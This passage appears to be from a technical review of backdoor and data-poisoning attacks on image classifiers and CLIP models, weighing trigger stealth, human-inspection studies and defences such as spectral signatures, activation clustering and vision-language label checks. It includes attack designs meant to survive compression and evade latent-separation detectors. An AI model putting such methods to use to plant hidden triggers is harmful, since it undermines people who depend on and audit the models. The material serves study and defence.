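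With a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on 200 ImageNet classes and 100% of the time on photos of 100 celebrities, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. With a rate of 2%, it still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested whether each trigger worked only on its own image by taking the change the encoder had made to one test image and adding it to another. The success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on faces. They suggest this may be because faces are so alike. For face recognition, the trigger therefore behaves much like a fixed pattern.

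The changes are also large for a trigger called "invisible". On ImageNet, the maximum pixel change was about 83 levels out of 255, compared with 23 for a faintly blended square and at most 3 for the 2019 hidden-text trigger. The researchers still judged their images natural-looking, and they found the blended square easy to see on dark backgrounds despite its better scores.

Because this attacker only supplies data, the victim has the falsely labeled images. Each ImageNet class had 500 training images. At a poisoning rate of 2%, 2,000 images from other classes would join the target class's 500, so four in five images with that label would show something else. At 10%, about 19 in 20 would.

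Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, compared the steganographic and warping triggers when the attacker can't control the training. They poisoned 10% of the data for an object detector. The steganographic trigger made the detector assign 83.73% of objects to the attacker's class, while the warp did so for only 26.48%. The warp could also have done worse because it was too slight for their images, which were much larger than those in the WaNet experiments.

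### Training the trigger and the classifier together

An attacker with full access to the model can go further and let the trigger and the classifier adapt to each other. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, add the output of a small generator network g to the image:

x' = x + g(x), with no value of g(x) larger than ε

The generator learns to make the classifier output the target class, while the classifier learns to give clean images their true labels and triggered images the target label, with equal weight on both tasks. Training could stall if both networks adjusted to each other at every step, so the generator that makes the poisoned images is replaced only once per epoch. After 50 epochs, the researchers freeze it and train only the classifier.

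The trigger can then be extremely faint. The experiments used ε = 0.005, slightly more than one level out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. When every image had the same target, the success rate rounded to 100% on all four datasets, and clean accuracy matched or slightly exceeded WaNet's.

Doan and colleagues saw no significant difference in performance for limits on trigger strength between 0.001 and 0.1. But on a 0-to-1 scale, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so rounding would erase the trigger when the picture was saved. An attacker using so faint a trigger would have to feed unrounded pixel values directly into the model.

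### Forty people and fifty traffic signs

Most earlier papers judged how well triggers were hidden by using similarity scores or the researchers' own visual inspection. Nguyen and Tran recruited 40 people. They picked 25 traffic-sign images at random and, for each attack, mixed them with triggered copies. Participants learned how the attack worked, then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine, giving 2,000 answers per attack. The "fooling rate" is the share of wrong answers, and guessing would give about 50%.

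Doan and colleagues repeated the test for LIRA. Wang and colleagues ran a smaller version in 2023, again with 40 people but with ten triggered and ten clean images per method. These are the wrong answers in per cent:

| Study | Trigger | On triggered images | On clean images | On all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | Patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Nguyen and Tran | Blended | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
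| Nguyen and Tran | Wavy stripes | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Nguyen and Tran | Reflection | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Nguyen and Tran | WaNet | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 |
| Doan and colleagues | LIRA | 60.8 | 40.0 | 50.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Blended | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Steganographic encoder | 33.75 | 34.75 | 34.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | WaNet | 42.3 | 28.5 | 35.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Painted-in object | 58.5 | 44.0 | 51.3 |

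The WaNet paper reports a maximum of 7.7% for earlier methods across all 50 images, compared with 28.0% for WaNet. WaNet's often-quoted 38.6% counts only the warped images, and the comparable maximum for earlier methods is 8.7%, for the patch. WaNet's result is about four times the earlier maximum on either count.

Still, viewers detected the warp much better than chance. They recognised 61.4% of the warped signs and wrongly suspected only 17.4% of the clean ones. The clues included round signs that weren't quite round and slightly curved edges. The 2023 study gave similar results for the warp with different pictures, which makes both studies' results more believable.

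Viewers missed only 1.4% of Blend's images in one study and 2% in the other, a smaller share than they missed with a plain patch, even though blending was meant to hide the trigger. A cartoon blended in at a ratio of 0.02, as in some of Chen and colleagues' poisoned photos, would probably have been harder to spot.

LIRA's viewers called 60.8% of the triggered signs genuine and 60.0% of the clean ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Doan and colleagues evidently copied their figures for the patch, blending, reflection and WaNet from the earlier table, since they match to the decimal. The WaNet and LIRA results therefore probably come from different groups of viewers, but the gap between them is too wide for that to explain all of it.

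Half the images in all these tests were triggered, a much higher share than someone screening a dataset would face. In a set of 50,000 images with 5,000 warped ones, an inspector performing at the rates in the WaNet study would flag about 3,070 warped images and 7,830 clean ones. An inspector who expected few bad images would presumably flag fewer of both.

### Other ways of asking

The last row of the table is for an attack by Wang and colleagues. They point out that an inspector never sees the original next to the poisoned copy, so a trigger can be visible as long as it looks like it belongs in the picture. They ask a language model for objects that would suit the pictures, have an image generator add one, and check the result with a vision-language model. Viewers did about as well as guessing when asked to tell dogs with a generated harness from dogs photographed in a real one. The 51.3%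 isn't directly comparable with the rest of the column, because viewers of the other attacks were asked whether someone had tampered with the picture.

Xiang and colleagues tested their clean-label trigger for AI-generated training images on human viewers in 2026. Twenty people viewed groups of five images, 200 groups for each of three datasets, and tried to pick the one poisoned image in each group. They picked wrongly 80.22% of the time on average. Random guessing among five images gives an 80% error rate, so the viewers did no better than chance, as with LIRA. The result is not directly comparable with WaNet's 38.6%.

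*Megatron* (2024) introduces a clean-label attack on transformers and uses the human test that is hardest for the attacker to pass. Viewers saw the clean and poisoned images side by side and had to pick the malicious one. For about half of the image pairs, fewer than 48% of the answers were right, which is close to guessing. This result doesn't show how easy the other pairs were.

In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024), 22 people marked the faces they thought were poisoned. The paper's own triggers, which alter natural features such as the mouth, aroused much less suspicion than most of the others tested, and WaNet's also aroused little.

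Whether people notice a trigger may depend more on its strength than on its type, so calling a trigger invisible means little without stating the strength at which people viewed it. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) tested triggers in recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Of 25 participants, 4% found a trigger that varies from input to input at a strength of 0.01, and 96% found it at 0.1.

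### Altered pictures and wrong labels

In all of these studies, viewers judged whether a picture looked altered, but none judged whether a picture matched its training label.

Leaving labels out of the tests with human viewers doesn't matter for clean-label attacks, whose labels are correct. For the other attacks, it omits the easier question of whether the label matches the image. A viewer who misses a slight bend in a stop sign would still see that its label is wrong.

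Outsiders don't see the labels in the WaNet and LIRA attacks, so the studies with human viewers still show whether someone watching the finished system would notice an odd input. The labels matter more for the steganographic attack. A fair test of it would mix its relabelled images with a dataset's ordinary labelling errors and count how many of each people caught.

### Compression, noise and printing

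A trigger too faint for people to notice is easy to destroy by accident. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, splits an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of slow and rapid waves, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of some step. The steps are large for rapid waves because people hardly notice fine detail. If a rapid wave has a strength of 3, the trigger raises it to 8, and the step is 40, both values round to 0 and the trigger is lost.

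Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, compressed triggered test images with JPEG and two other formats, and the success rate of common attacks fell below 10%. The triggers included a logo as well as noise, so compression can also disable visible triggers. In another study, Wang and colleagues applied JPEG, random noise and blurring to photos of dogs, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Compression and noise disabled almost all the invisible triggers. Both groups compressed heavily, with JPEG quality set to 50 in the first study and 1 to 30 in the second, on a scale that goes up to 100. Gentler compression would presumably do less damage.

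Printing is harsher still. Wang and colleagues printed triggered test images and photographed the prints. These are the success rates before and after, in per cent, with a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Trigger | Dogs, digital | Dogs, printed | Food, digital | Food, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.57 | 0.00 | 99.64 | 6.67 |
| Blend | 97.29 | 26.19 | 93.48 | 33.33 |
| Steganographic encoder | 99.43 | 0.00 | 96.12 | 6.67 |
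| WaNet | 99.57 | 76.19 | 34.91 | 20.00 |
| Painted-in object | 95.65 | 97.62 | 93.91 | 93.33 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 42 dogs and 30 dishes, so small differences mean nothing. WaNet seems to survive best among the older triggers on dogs, but its model classified only a third of the clean printed photos correctly, and even without printing its clean accuracy was about 20 points below the BadNets model's. In Nguyen and Tran's own test, with 50 clean and 50 warped pictures photographed from a screen, the attack still worked 96% of the time. The visible patch failed too, so faint triggers aren't the only fragile ones. On a face-verification task, the steganographic trigger fell much less, from 89.10% to 78.24%.

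Compression can also stop a backdoor from forming. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, point out that researchers usually train on poisoned images exactly as the attacker made them, whereas real datasets are distributed as compressed files. If saving the dataset in compressed form removes the trigger, the victim's network trains on mislabelled pictures with no trigger in them. In their tests, stronger compression sharply reduced the success of invisible triggers, and so did removing fine detail from triggered test images. The hidden text of 2019 is even easier to remove, because a defender can overwrite the lowest bits with random values, as Wang and colleagues noted in their 2022 paper on random pixel patterns.

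Xue and colleagues made a backdoor attack survive image compression by training the model on triggered images and compressed copies of them, and penalising any difference between the network's internal features for the two. This kept the attack's success rate above 97%, but the attacker has to run the training.

In Li, Chen and Chen's attack, the attacker needs to control only the data. Many compression programs can use more bits for chosen regions of an image, and the victim can open the resulting files with ordinary software. In one version, the attacker uses the extra bits where the trigger sits, so that it survives compression. In the other, the trigger is the arrangement of sharper and blurrier regions that compression leaves, with no added pattern. The attacker must also compress the clean images. In the first version, they get similar maps of extra bits, so that the maps don't reveal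 which images are poisoned. In the second, they are compressed evenly. The attacker therefore has to publish the entire dataset, and can't just add a few images to someone else's.

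## Finding the poisoned images, 2018 to 2026

Software that screens a training set can check whether each image matches its label, which the people who tested WaNet and LIRA could not do because they were not given the labels. It can also train a network on the data and look for images that the network represents in an unusual way.

### How many pictures to open

Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to the 50,000 of CIFAR-10 and labels them all "bird". About 1% of the set is now poisoned, so a random sample of 50 images has a 39% chance of including at least one poisoned image. The bird class now holds 5,500 images, 500 of them poisoned, so a random sample of 50 from that class has a 99% chance of including at least one, and includes four or five on average.

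Checking a single class saves work only if the inspector knows which class is poisoned. Otherwise the inspector has to take 50 pictures from each of the ten classes, and 500 pictures drawn at random from the whole set would also include a poisoned one 99% of the time. In both samples, the mislabelled pictures all carry the same label. If accidental mistakes were spread evenly across the ten classes, five of them would share a label only about once in 10,000 samples. Real mistakes are less even, since people confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks, but five trucks and ships labelled "bird" would still look odd.

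Counting the images in each class can show which class to inspect. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images per class, so a class of 5,500 stands out. Arazzi and Nocera (2026) note in *LoRA as Oracle* that relabelling 20% of a ten-class dataset raises the target class from 10% to about 28% of the data. They argue that at this rate, detectors that analyse the training set identify the target class no better than a simple count. Counting works less well on datasets with uneven class sizes, such as the face photos used by Chen and colleagues.

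Fewer poisoned images make the audit much harder:

| Poisoned images added to CIFAR-10 | 50 pictures from the whole set include one | 50 pictures from the target class include one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 150 | 14% | 77% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

The BadNets patch needs only about 150 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, and Feng and colleagues report success with five. An inspector who already knew the target class would have to look at about 2,260 of its 5,005 images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those five.

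### Comparing a picture with its neighbours

One method checks every picture automatically. It uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then compares the picture's label with those of its neighbours, the pictures with the most similar lists. If a picture is labelled "bird" and nine of its ten closest neighbours are labelled "truck", its label is probably wrong. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, tested a method of this type called SimiFeat, using ten neighbours. One version takes a vote among the neighbours' labels, and the other ranks all the pictures by how badly their labels fit those of their neighbours and removes the worst.

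The network that produces the lists should not be trained on the suspect labels, because it may then place all the triggered trucks close together, where their neighbours will have the same false label. A network trained on other photographs, or on these pictures without their labels, should group the pictures by what they show. If 500 poisoned images are drawn evenly from nine classes, about 56 are trucks, compared with 5,000 clean trucks. A triggered truck would then have, on average, only about 0.1 poisoned images among its ten neighbours, so the vote should go heavily against "bird".

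That calculation assumes that the trigger hardly affects the label-free representation, which may not be true of a strong trigger. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, ran the DBD defence, which first trains an encoder on the images alone. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, DBD reduced the attack success rate to 2.6% for WaNet and 2.4% for the steganographic, image-specific trigger of Li and colleagues. Blend still succeeded 100% of the time, possibly because a network can pick up the cartoon laid over every poisoned image even when it trains without labels.

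### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for labels that a classifier confidently disagrees with. It sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the classifier gives that class on pictures labelled with it. If the threshold for trucks is 0.8, a picture labelled "bird" that gets a truck probability of 0.9 is probably mislabelled.

Turner and colleagues' filter worked in a similar way, but they trained their classifier on 1,024 clean images. Users of confident learning often train the classifier on the suspect data. This is fairly safe when the data contains only scattered, accidental labeling mistakes, because no pattern predicts them. A trigger does predict the false label, so a network that has learned the backdoor gives a triggered truck a high probability of being a "bird". Training on one half of the data and checking the other doesn't solve the problem,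 because the trigger is in both halves.

### Asking a vision-language model

Zhu and colleagues' own method checks whether a label fits its image by putting questions about the image to InstructBLIP, a model that understands pictures and text. Some questions are general, such as a request to describe the image briefly, and are the same for all labels. ChatGPT wrote the others for each label, for example whether the object is designed for flying if the label is "airplane". ChatGPT then judges whether the general descriptions match the label, and a simple program checks the other answers for "yes" or "no".

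A picture's score is the share of answers that fit its label, and the method removes any picture that scores below 0.5. On CIFAR-10 there are six questions per picture. Suppose a picture of a truck with a trigger is labelled "bird". InstructBLIP describes a red truck in both general answers, correctly answers "no" to three questions about birds and wrongly answers "yes" to a fourth. Only one of the six answers fits the label, so the picture scores 0.17 and the method removes it.

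They compared this with a check that needs less computation and uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The check scores how well a picture fits the sentence "a photo of" followed by its label, and removes pictures that score below a fixed threshold. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images that each method found and the percentage of clean images that it wrongly flagged. About 9% of each dataset was poisoned, except for ImageNet-100, where the share was nearly 10%. The dog dataset has ten breeds.

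| Dataset | Check | Blend | Steganographic | WaNet | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VDC | 99.87 | 99.91 | 99.96 | 2.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 48.02 | 51.95 | 34.60 | 1.98 |
| ImageNet-100 | VDC | 99.94 | 99.98 | 99.94 | 1.55 |
| ImageNet-100 | CLIP | 77.52 | 77.90 | 82.20 | 1.84 |
| Ten dog breeds | VDC | 97.50 | 98.89 | 98.89 | 4.12 |
| Ten dog breeds | CLIP | 4.44 | 4.58 | 9.58 | 3.23 |

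VDC detected the visible BadNets patch 99.93% of the time on CIFAR-10, almost exactly as often as the hidden triggers, so hiding the trigger did not help the attacker avoid detection. The false-alarm rate does not depend on the attack, because VDC involves no training on the suspect data and uses the same questions about the same clean images each time. After Zhu and colleagues removed the flagged images and trained a new network on CIFAR-10, Blend succeeded 1.23% of the time, the steganographic trigger 1.12% and WaNet 0.94%.

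Clean pictures greatly outnumber poisoned ones, so even with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, most flagged pictures can be clean. In a test with only 450 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, VDC still found at least 99.5% of those with the three hidden triggers. It also flagged about 1,350 of the 49,550 clean pictures, so three in four flagged pictures were clean. Removing these does little harm to a training set of that size. To check for an attack, one can sort the flagged pictures by label. If false alarms fall evenly, each class has about 135 of them, and the target class has nearly 600 flagged pictures in all.

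### Honest mistakes and similar classes

A label check finds wrong labels, whatever their cause. Zhu and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images a random wrong label, in addition to poisoning 9%, and counted how many of the bad images of both kinds each method found:

| Method | Blend | Steganographic | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 33.11 | 33.85 | 33.77 |
| SimiFeat, with voting | 77.94 | 85.73 | 87.48 |
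| SCAn | 45.64 | 44.67 | 43.89 |
| VDC | 99.40 | 99.41 | 99.43 |

SCAn looks inside a trained network for poisoned images instead of checking labels. Poisoned images made up about 47% of the bad images here, so SCAn would score roughly its 44% to 46% if it found nearly every poisoned image and no ordinary mistakes. Confident learning's 33% would fit finding about two-thirds of the ordinary mistakes and none of the poisoned images. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two kinds, so neither reading is certain.

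Wrong labels are harder to detect when the classes are similar. In another test, Zhu and colleagues mislabelled 40% of the images without adding triggers. With random wrong labels on CIFAR-10, confident learning found 85.05% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 8.75% of the correct labels. On the dog breeds it found 90.78% of the mistakes but also flagged 71.37% of the correct labels, too many to be useful. SimiFeat's voting version wrongly flagged 11.73% of the correct labels on the dog breeds, and VDC flagged 7.90%.

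SimiFeat also does worse when all the mislabelled pictures in a class get the same wrong label. If 40% of trucks are labelled "bird", that label will sometimes win the vote among a truck's ten neighbours by chance, whereas random mistakes split the wrong votes among nine classes. SimiFeat's voting version found 98.80% of random mistakes on CIFAR-10 but only 59.67% when every mistake moved a picture to the next class in the list. An attacker who relabels pictures from a single source class also gives them all the same wrong label, but a few hundred false labels among 5,000 pictures is far below 40%.

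### From flagged images to a repaired model

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that VDC can't find clean-label attacks, because the poisoned images' labels fit the pictures. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second test. They start from a network the victim has already trained on the suspect data and give each image two scores, both of the form −log p, where p is the probability a model assigns to the image's label.

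- CLIP supplies the p for one score. A high value means that the label doesn't fit the picture, which points to a false label.
- The suspect network, five passes into its training, supplies the p for the other. An unusually low value means that the network learned the image suspiciously fast, as it does when a trigger predicts the label.

The method then ranks the images on each score. Images that look normal on both rankings form a clean set, images at the suspicious end of either form a triggered set, and those in between are left out. The method continues training the suspect network on the clean set, trains it in reverse on the triggered set, and moves the network's answers for the triggered images towards CLIP's.

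With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this defence reduced Blend's success rate from 99.8% to 0.0%, WaNet's from 96.9% to 0.3% and the steganographic trigger's from 97.3% to 0.0%. It left three clean-label attacks with success rates of 0.1% or less. Accuracy on clean images averaged 93.2% over 11 attacks, slightly higher than without the defence, and the whole process took under three minutes.

These results seem to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' tests, where the CLIP check missed half or more of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10. The difference is probably that Xu and colleagues use rankings instead of a fixed threshold and don't need to find every poisoned image. They need a mostly clean set to keep the network accurate and enough triggered images to make it forget the trigger. In one test, their version of CLIP was right only 7.5% of the time, but the attacks still succeeded only 0.7% of the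 time. Such a weak model gives little information about labels, so the method must have relied heavily on the suspect network's own score.

*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) moves the label check from the training set to the finished system. An independent vision-language model checks the classifier's answers as they come in, so tampering with the classifier's weights does not affect the checker. The paper names two difficulties. General models do worse on specialised tasks than the classifiers they are meant to check, and the gap in score between a right and a wrong answer varies so much from picture to picture that no fixed threshold works well.

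### Millions of pictures with captions

Checking labels takes a lot of computation on very large datasets. Asking the vision-language model six questions about each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures requires 300,000 answers, and three million pictures would require 18 million. Collections of that size often have captions instead of class labels, so there is no target folder to open or class count to compare.

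Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied backdoor attacks on CLIP models in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. The attacks almost always succeeded when 0.01% of the training pairs were poisoned. In a dataset of three million pairs, that would be 300 pairs, and an inspector would have to look at about 30,000 random pairs for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

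They found that poisoned images lie in unusually sparse regions of a trained CLIP model's representation, so standard outlier detectors can find them without comparing images with captions. These detectors compare an image's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. With four graphics cards, the method can clean CC3M, a web collection of image-caption pairs, in 15 minutes. It also found a backdoor in CC3M that nobody had planted on purpose and that a popular open-source model had already learned.

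*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) returns to comparing images with captions, using image and text encoders trained by others. One of its measures is the share of clean pairs that a detector flags when it must catch every poisoned one. This test is demanding but sensible when a few hundred pairs among millions are enough for an attack.

### Why relabelled images stand out inside the network

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that nobody can detect poisoned images without assuming something about the data or the attack. A label check assumes that the poisoned images have false labels. Many other detectors assume that a class's poisoned and clean images are separated in the model's latent space.

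False labels tend to produce this separation. Suppose a network gives a picture of a truck a score of 8 for "truck" and 1 for "bird". If an attacker adds a trigger and labels the picture "bird", the network can fit the label only if the trigger raises the bird score by more than 7 points relative to the truck score. Real birds get their score from features such as wings and beaks, without the trigger. Pictures labelled "bird" therefore include one group with strong bird features and another with truck features and a very strong response to the trigger.

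Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) give this explanation and a related one in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They argue that a network that learns the shortcut from trigger to target is learning two nearly unrelated tasks, so nothing pushes it to represent their images alike.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), by Tran, Li and Mądry, uses this separation to find the poisoned images. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes the representations of all the images with one label, and subtracts their average. The defender then finds the direction in which the representations vary most, which is the top singular vector of the resulting matrix. Each image's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender removes the images with the highest scores, repeats the procedure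 for every label, and trains a new network on the remaining images.

A simplified case shows why this works and when it doesn't. Suppose that clean images vary by one unit in every direction, and that one feature responds to the trigger, with an average of 0 on clean images and 5 on poisoned ones. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, the variance along that feature is

1 + ε(1 − ε) · 5²

At ε = 0.1 the variance along the trigger feature is 3.25, compared with 1 in every other direction, so the method picks the trigger feature. The class average along it is 0.5, so a typical poisoned image scores (5 − 0.5)² = 20.25 and a typical clean one scores 0.5² = 0.25.

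At ε = 0.03 the variance is only 1.73. Some ordinary features in a real network vary more than others, and if one had a variance of 2, the method would score images along the wrong direction. At ε = 0.47 the direction is right, but the average lies almost midway between the two groups. A typical poisoned image scores 7.0 and a typical clean one 5.5, which is too close to separate them reliably.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding a small visible mark (a pixel, an X or an L) to images of one class and giving them another class's label. They poisoned 250 or 500 images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. One round of removal caught every poisoned image in nine of the 16 experiments. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the new network gave the attacker's answer only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

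In their measurements, as the calculation predicts, adding marked planes to the bird class raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The method still worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class, which made the clean images more varied. It did not work on raw pixels, because ordinary pictures differ too much from one another.

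### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, also from 2018, divides the images instead of ranking them. For each label, the standard k-means algorithm splits the images' representations into two groups, so that each lies closer to the centre of its own group than to the other's. It produces two groups even for a label with no poisoned images, so the defender also needs a rule for deciding whether the split is a sign of poisoning. If it is, the defender removes the group that looks poisoned.

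The silhouette score is a common measure of how well two groups separate. If an image's average distance is 2 to its own group and 5 to the other, its score is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. Qi and colleagues averaged such scores over the target class in CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with 150 poisoned images. They also ran four detectors. SCAn tests statistically whether a class is a mixture of two groups. SPECTRE is a later version of spectral signatures that first estimates how clean images normally vary, so that the trigger's direction stands out more. The table gives the share of poisoned images found, in per cent:

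| | BadNets patch | Steganographic | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0 | 63.5 | 53.8 |
| Activation clustering | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCAn | 99.1 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 100 | 100 | 96.4 |

The visible patch was the easiest to find. Qi and colleagues were surprised that images poisoned with Blend, one of the oldest attacks, separated less from the clean ones than those of several newer attacks considered stealthy, and least of all the attacks. The steganographic trigger changes every image differently, but its images formed a distinct group, and SPECTRE found all of them. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write that many classical data-cleaning tools work on patches but struggle with triggers that vary from image to image. The table's results match this for activation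 clustering, but not for SPECTRE.

The number of poisoned images matters at least as much as the trigger. These are results for spectral signatures against Blend on CIFAR-10, from two papers with different settings:

| Test | Poisoned images | Poisoned images found | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 150 | 53.8% | 4.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 450 | 99.8% | 12.7% |
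| Zhu and colleagues | 4,500 | 61.4% | 48.9% |

In the last case of the worked example, 4,500 poisoned images make up 47% of the target class. The method found 61% of the poisoned images but also flagged nearly half the clean ones, which is little better than picking at random. On ImageNet-100, Zhu and colleagues added 4,950 poisoned images to a target class of 500, leaving the clean images in the minority. SPECTRE then found 45% of the poisoned images and flagged 51% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. These failures do not help an attacker much, because a class in which nine in ten images are mislabelled is easy to spot by eye.

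Some detectors miss many warped images at those rates. SCAn detected 90.93% of WaNet's poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 58.97% on ImageNet-100 and 12.54% on the dog breeds. VDC, which does not inspect the internals of a network trained on the poisoned data, detected about 99% or more on all three.

### An attack that mixes the two groups

Qi and colleagues also designed attacks to avoid latent separation when the attacker can only contribute data. These attacks put the trigger on extra images that keep their true labels, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone to predict the target class. It has to combine the trigger with other features of the picture, which draws the poisoned images closer to the clean ones in latent space.

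The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, Qi and colleagues use faint, varied fragments of the trigger in training and the complete, stronger trigger at test time. This is their main reason for weakening the trigger in training, whereas Chen and colleagues had done so to escape human inspectors. The varied fragments also keep the poisoned images from forming one tight group.

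They made one version from Blend and one from patches, each with 150 falsely labelled images on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of these images found and the attack success rate after the defender removes the flagged images and retrains, both in per cent:

| Detector | Adaptive Blend: found | Success after cleaning | Adaptive patch: found | Success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 | – | 97.5 |
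| Spectral signatures | 13.3 | 62.0 | 10.0 | 93.1 |
| Activation clustering | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| SCAn | 0.0 | 78.2 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 6.9 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 |

The silhouette scores fell to 0.11 for the Blend version and 0.09 for the patches. Both parts of the design were necessary. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE found 67.3% of the poisoned images in the Blend version. With those images but an ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded only 52.1% of the time before any defence. Using fewer poisoned images did not prevent detection, since SPECTRE still found 84% of the poisoned images when an ordinary Blend attack used only 50.

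The attack lowered Blend's success rate from 89.0% to 76.5%, and to 56.5% when the attacker added 450 correctly labelled images instead of 150. With 1,000 falsely labelled images, the detectors began to find them again. Qi and colleagues could also still see a small difference between the poisoned and clean groups when they drew the best possible boundary knowing which images were poisoned.

The false labels also remain visible. The attackers drew the 150 images from all ten classes, so about 135 of them show something other than the target class. A random sample of 50 images labeled as the target class would include at least one of these about three-quarters of the time. A program can also check labels against pictures without relying on how the poisoned network represents them.

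### Traces in directions and weights

Someone who receives only a finished model has no labels to check. Neural Cleanse and ABS search the model for a working trigger, while ULP uses its outputs on special test images to detect a backdoor. More recent methods search the model's weights for the backdoor.

To find the single direction that carries the backdoor in a vision transformer, Karayalçin and colleagues ran the same images through the network with and without the trigger and averaged the differences in its internal activity. If a clean image gives (1, 2) and its triggered copy (1, 5), the difference is (0, 3). The average over many images is the backdoor's direction. They then removed that direction from the weights:

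W′ = W − r rᵀ W

where r is the direction, scaled to length 1. In 33 networks, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and clean accuracy from 82.8% to 82.0%. The method requires the trigger, so it is a research tool and not a defence.

The direction also helped to show that the network processes hidden and visible triggers differently. The network collects information from all the squares of an image in one summary vector. WaNet, the steganographic trigger and BPP, which reduces the number of colours, reached this vector in earlier layers than patches and the blended cartoon did. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that faint changes spread over the image can be detected in each square separately. Detecting a patch or a cartoon depends more on which parts of the image the network attends to.

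They turned this difference into a test that needs no images and takes about a minute per model. The final layer has a row of weights for each class that determines what raises that class's score. A shortcut should make the early layers produce strong output in the direction of the target class's row. The test multiplies each row by the early layers' weights and counts the large values. It reports a backdoor if the highest count exceeds the second highest by more than three times the spread of the other classes' counts.

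The test easily found WaNet and BPP, gave borderline results for the steganographic trigger and failed on patch triggers. In this case, the triggers that people find hardest to see were the easiest to find in the weights. Tajalli and colleagues also found a weak tendency for less visible attacks to leave larger traces in the weights. Karayalçin and colleagues caution that an attacker who controls the training could evade their test fairly easily.

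Abad and colleagues measured similar directions in convolutional networks for BadNets, Blend, WaNet and a trigger that varies with the input. When they multiplied the final layer's weights by the direction, the result was large for the target class and small for the others. Any change that moves the features in that direction therefore raises the target's score, whatever it looks like in the image. Even a trigger that is unique to each image can move the features in the same direction every time, so defenders can look for that direction.

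Arazzi and Nocera search for the target class without knowing the trigger. They add a small set of extra weights to a trained model and train only those, once for each class, to push the model towards that class. They expect a backdoored model's target class to need only a small change that aligns well with the existing weights, so they give high scores to classes with such changes.

In models trained at a 20% poisoning rate, this ranked the true target first 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. Once it had found the target, Arazzi and Nocera removed the backdoor by training the extra weights again. These are the attack success rates that remained, in per cent:

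| Dataset | BadNets patch | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 18.5 | 48.5 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.8 | 13.6 | 31.6 |
| Traffic signs | 7.2 | 3.2 | 18.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.1 | 7.3 | 17.7 |

No trigger was consistently the hardest to remove, and results for the same trigger varied between models, with a standard deviation of up to 43 points. Some tests show a clear advantage for either hidden or visible triggers, but these results do not.

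Low poisoning rates hindered the method much more than the type of trigger did. On CIFAR-10, it lists one or more suspect classes, depending on its confidence. At a 20% poisoning rate, it listed 1.8 classes on average and included the true target 96% of the time. At 1%, it listed 3.1 of the ten classes on average and included the target 42% of the time, compared with 30% for three classes picked at random.
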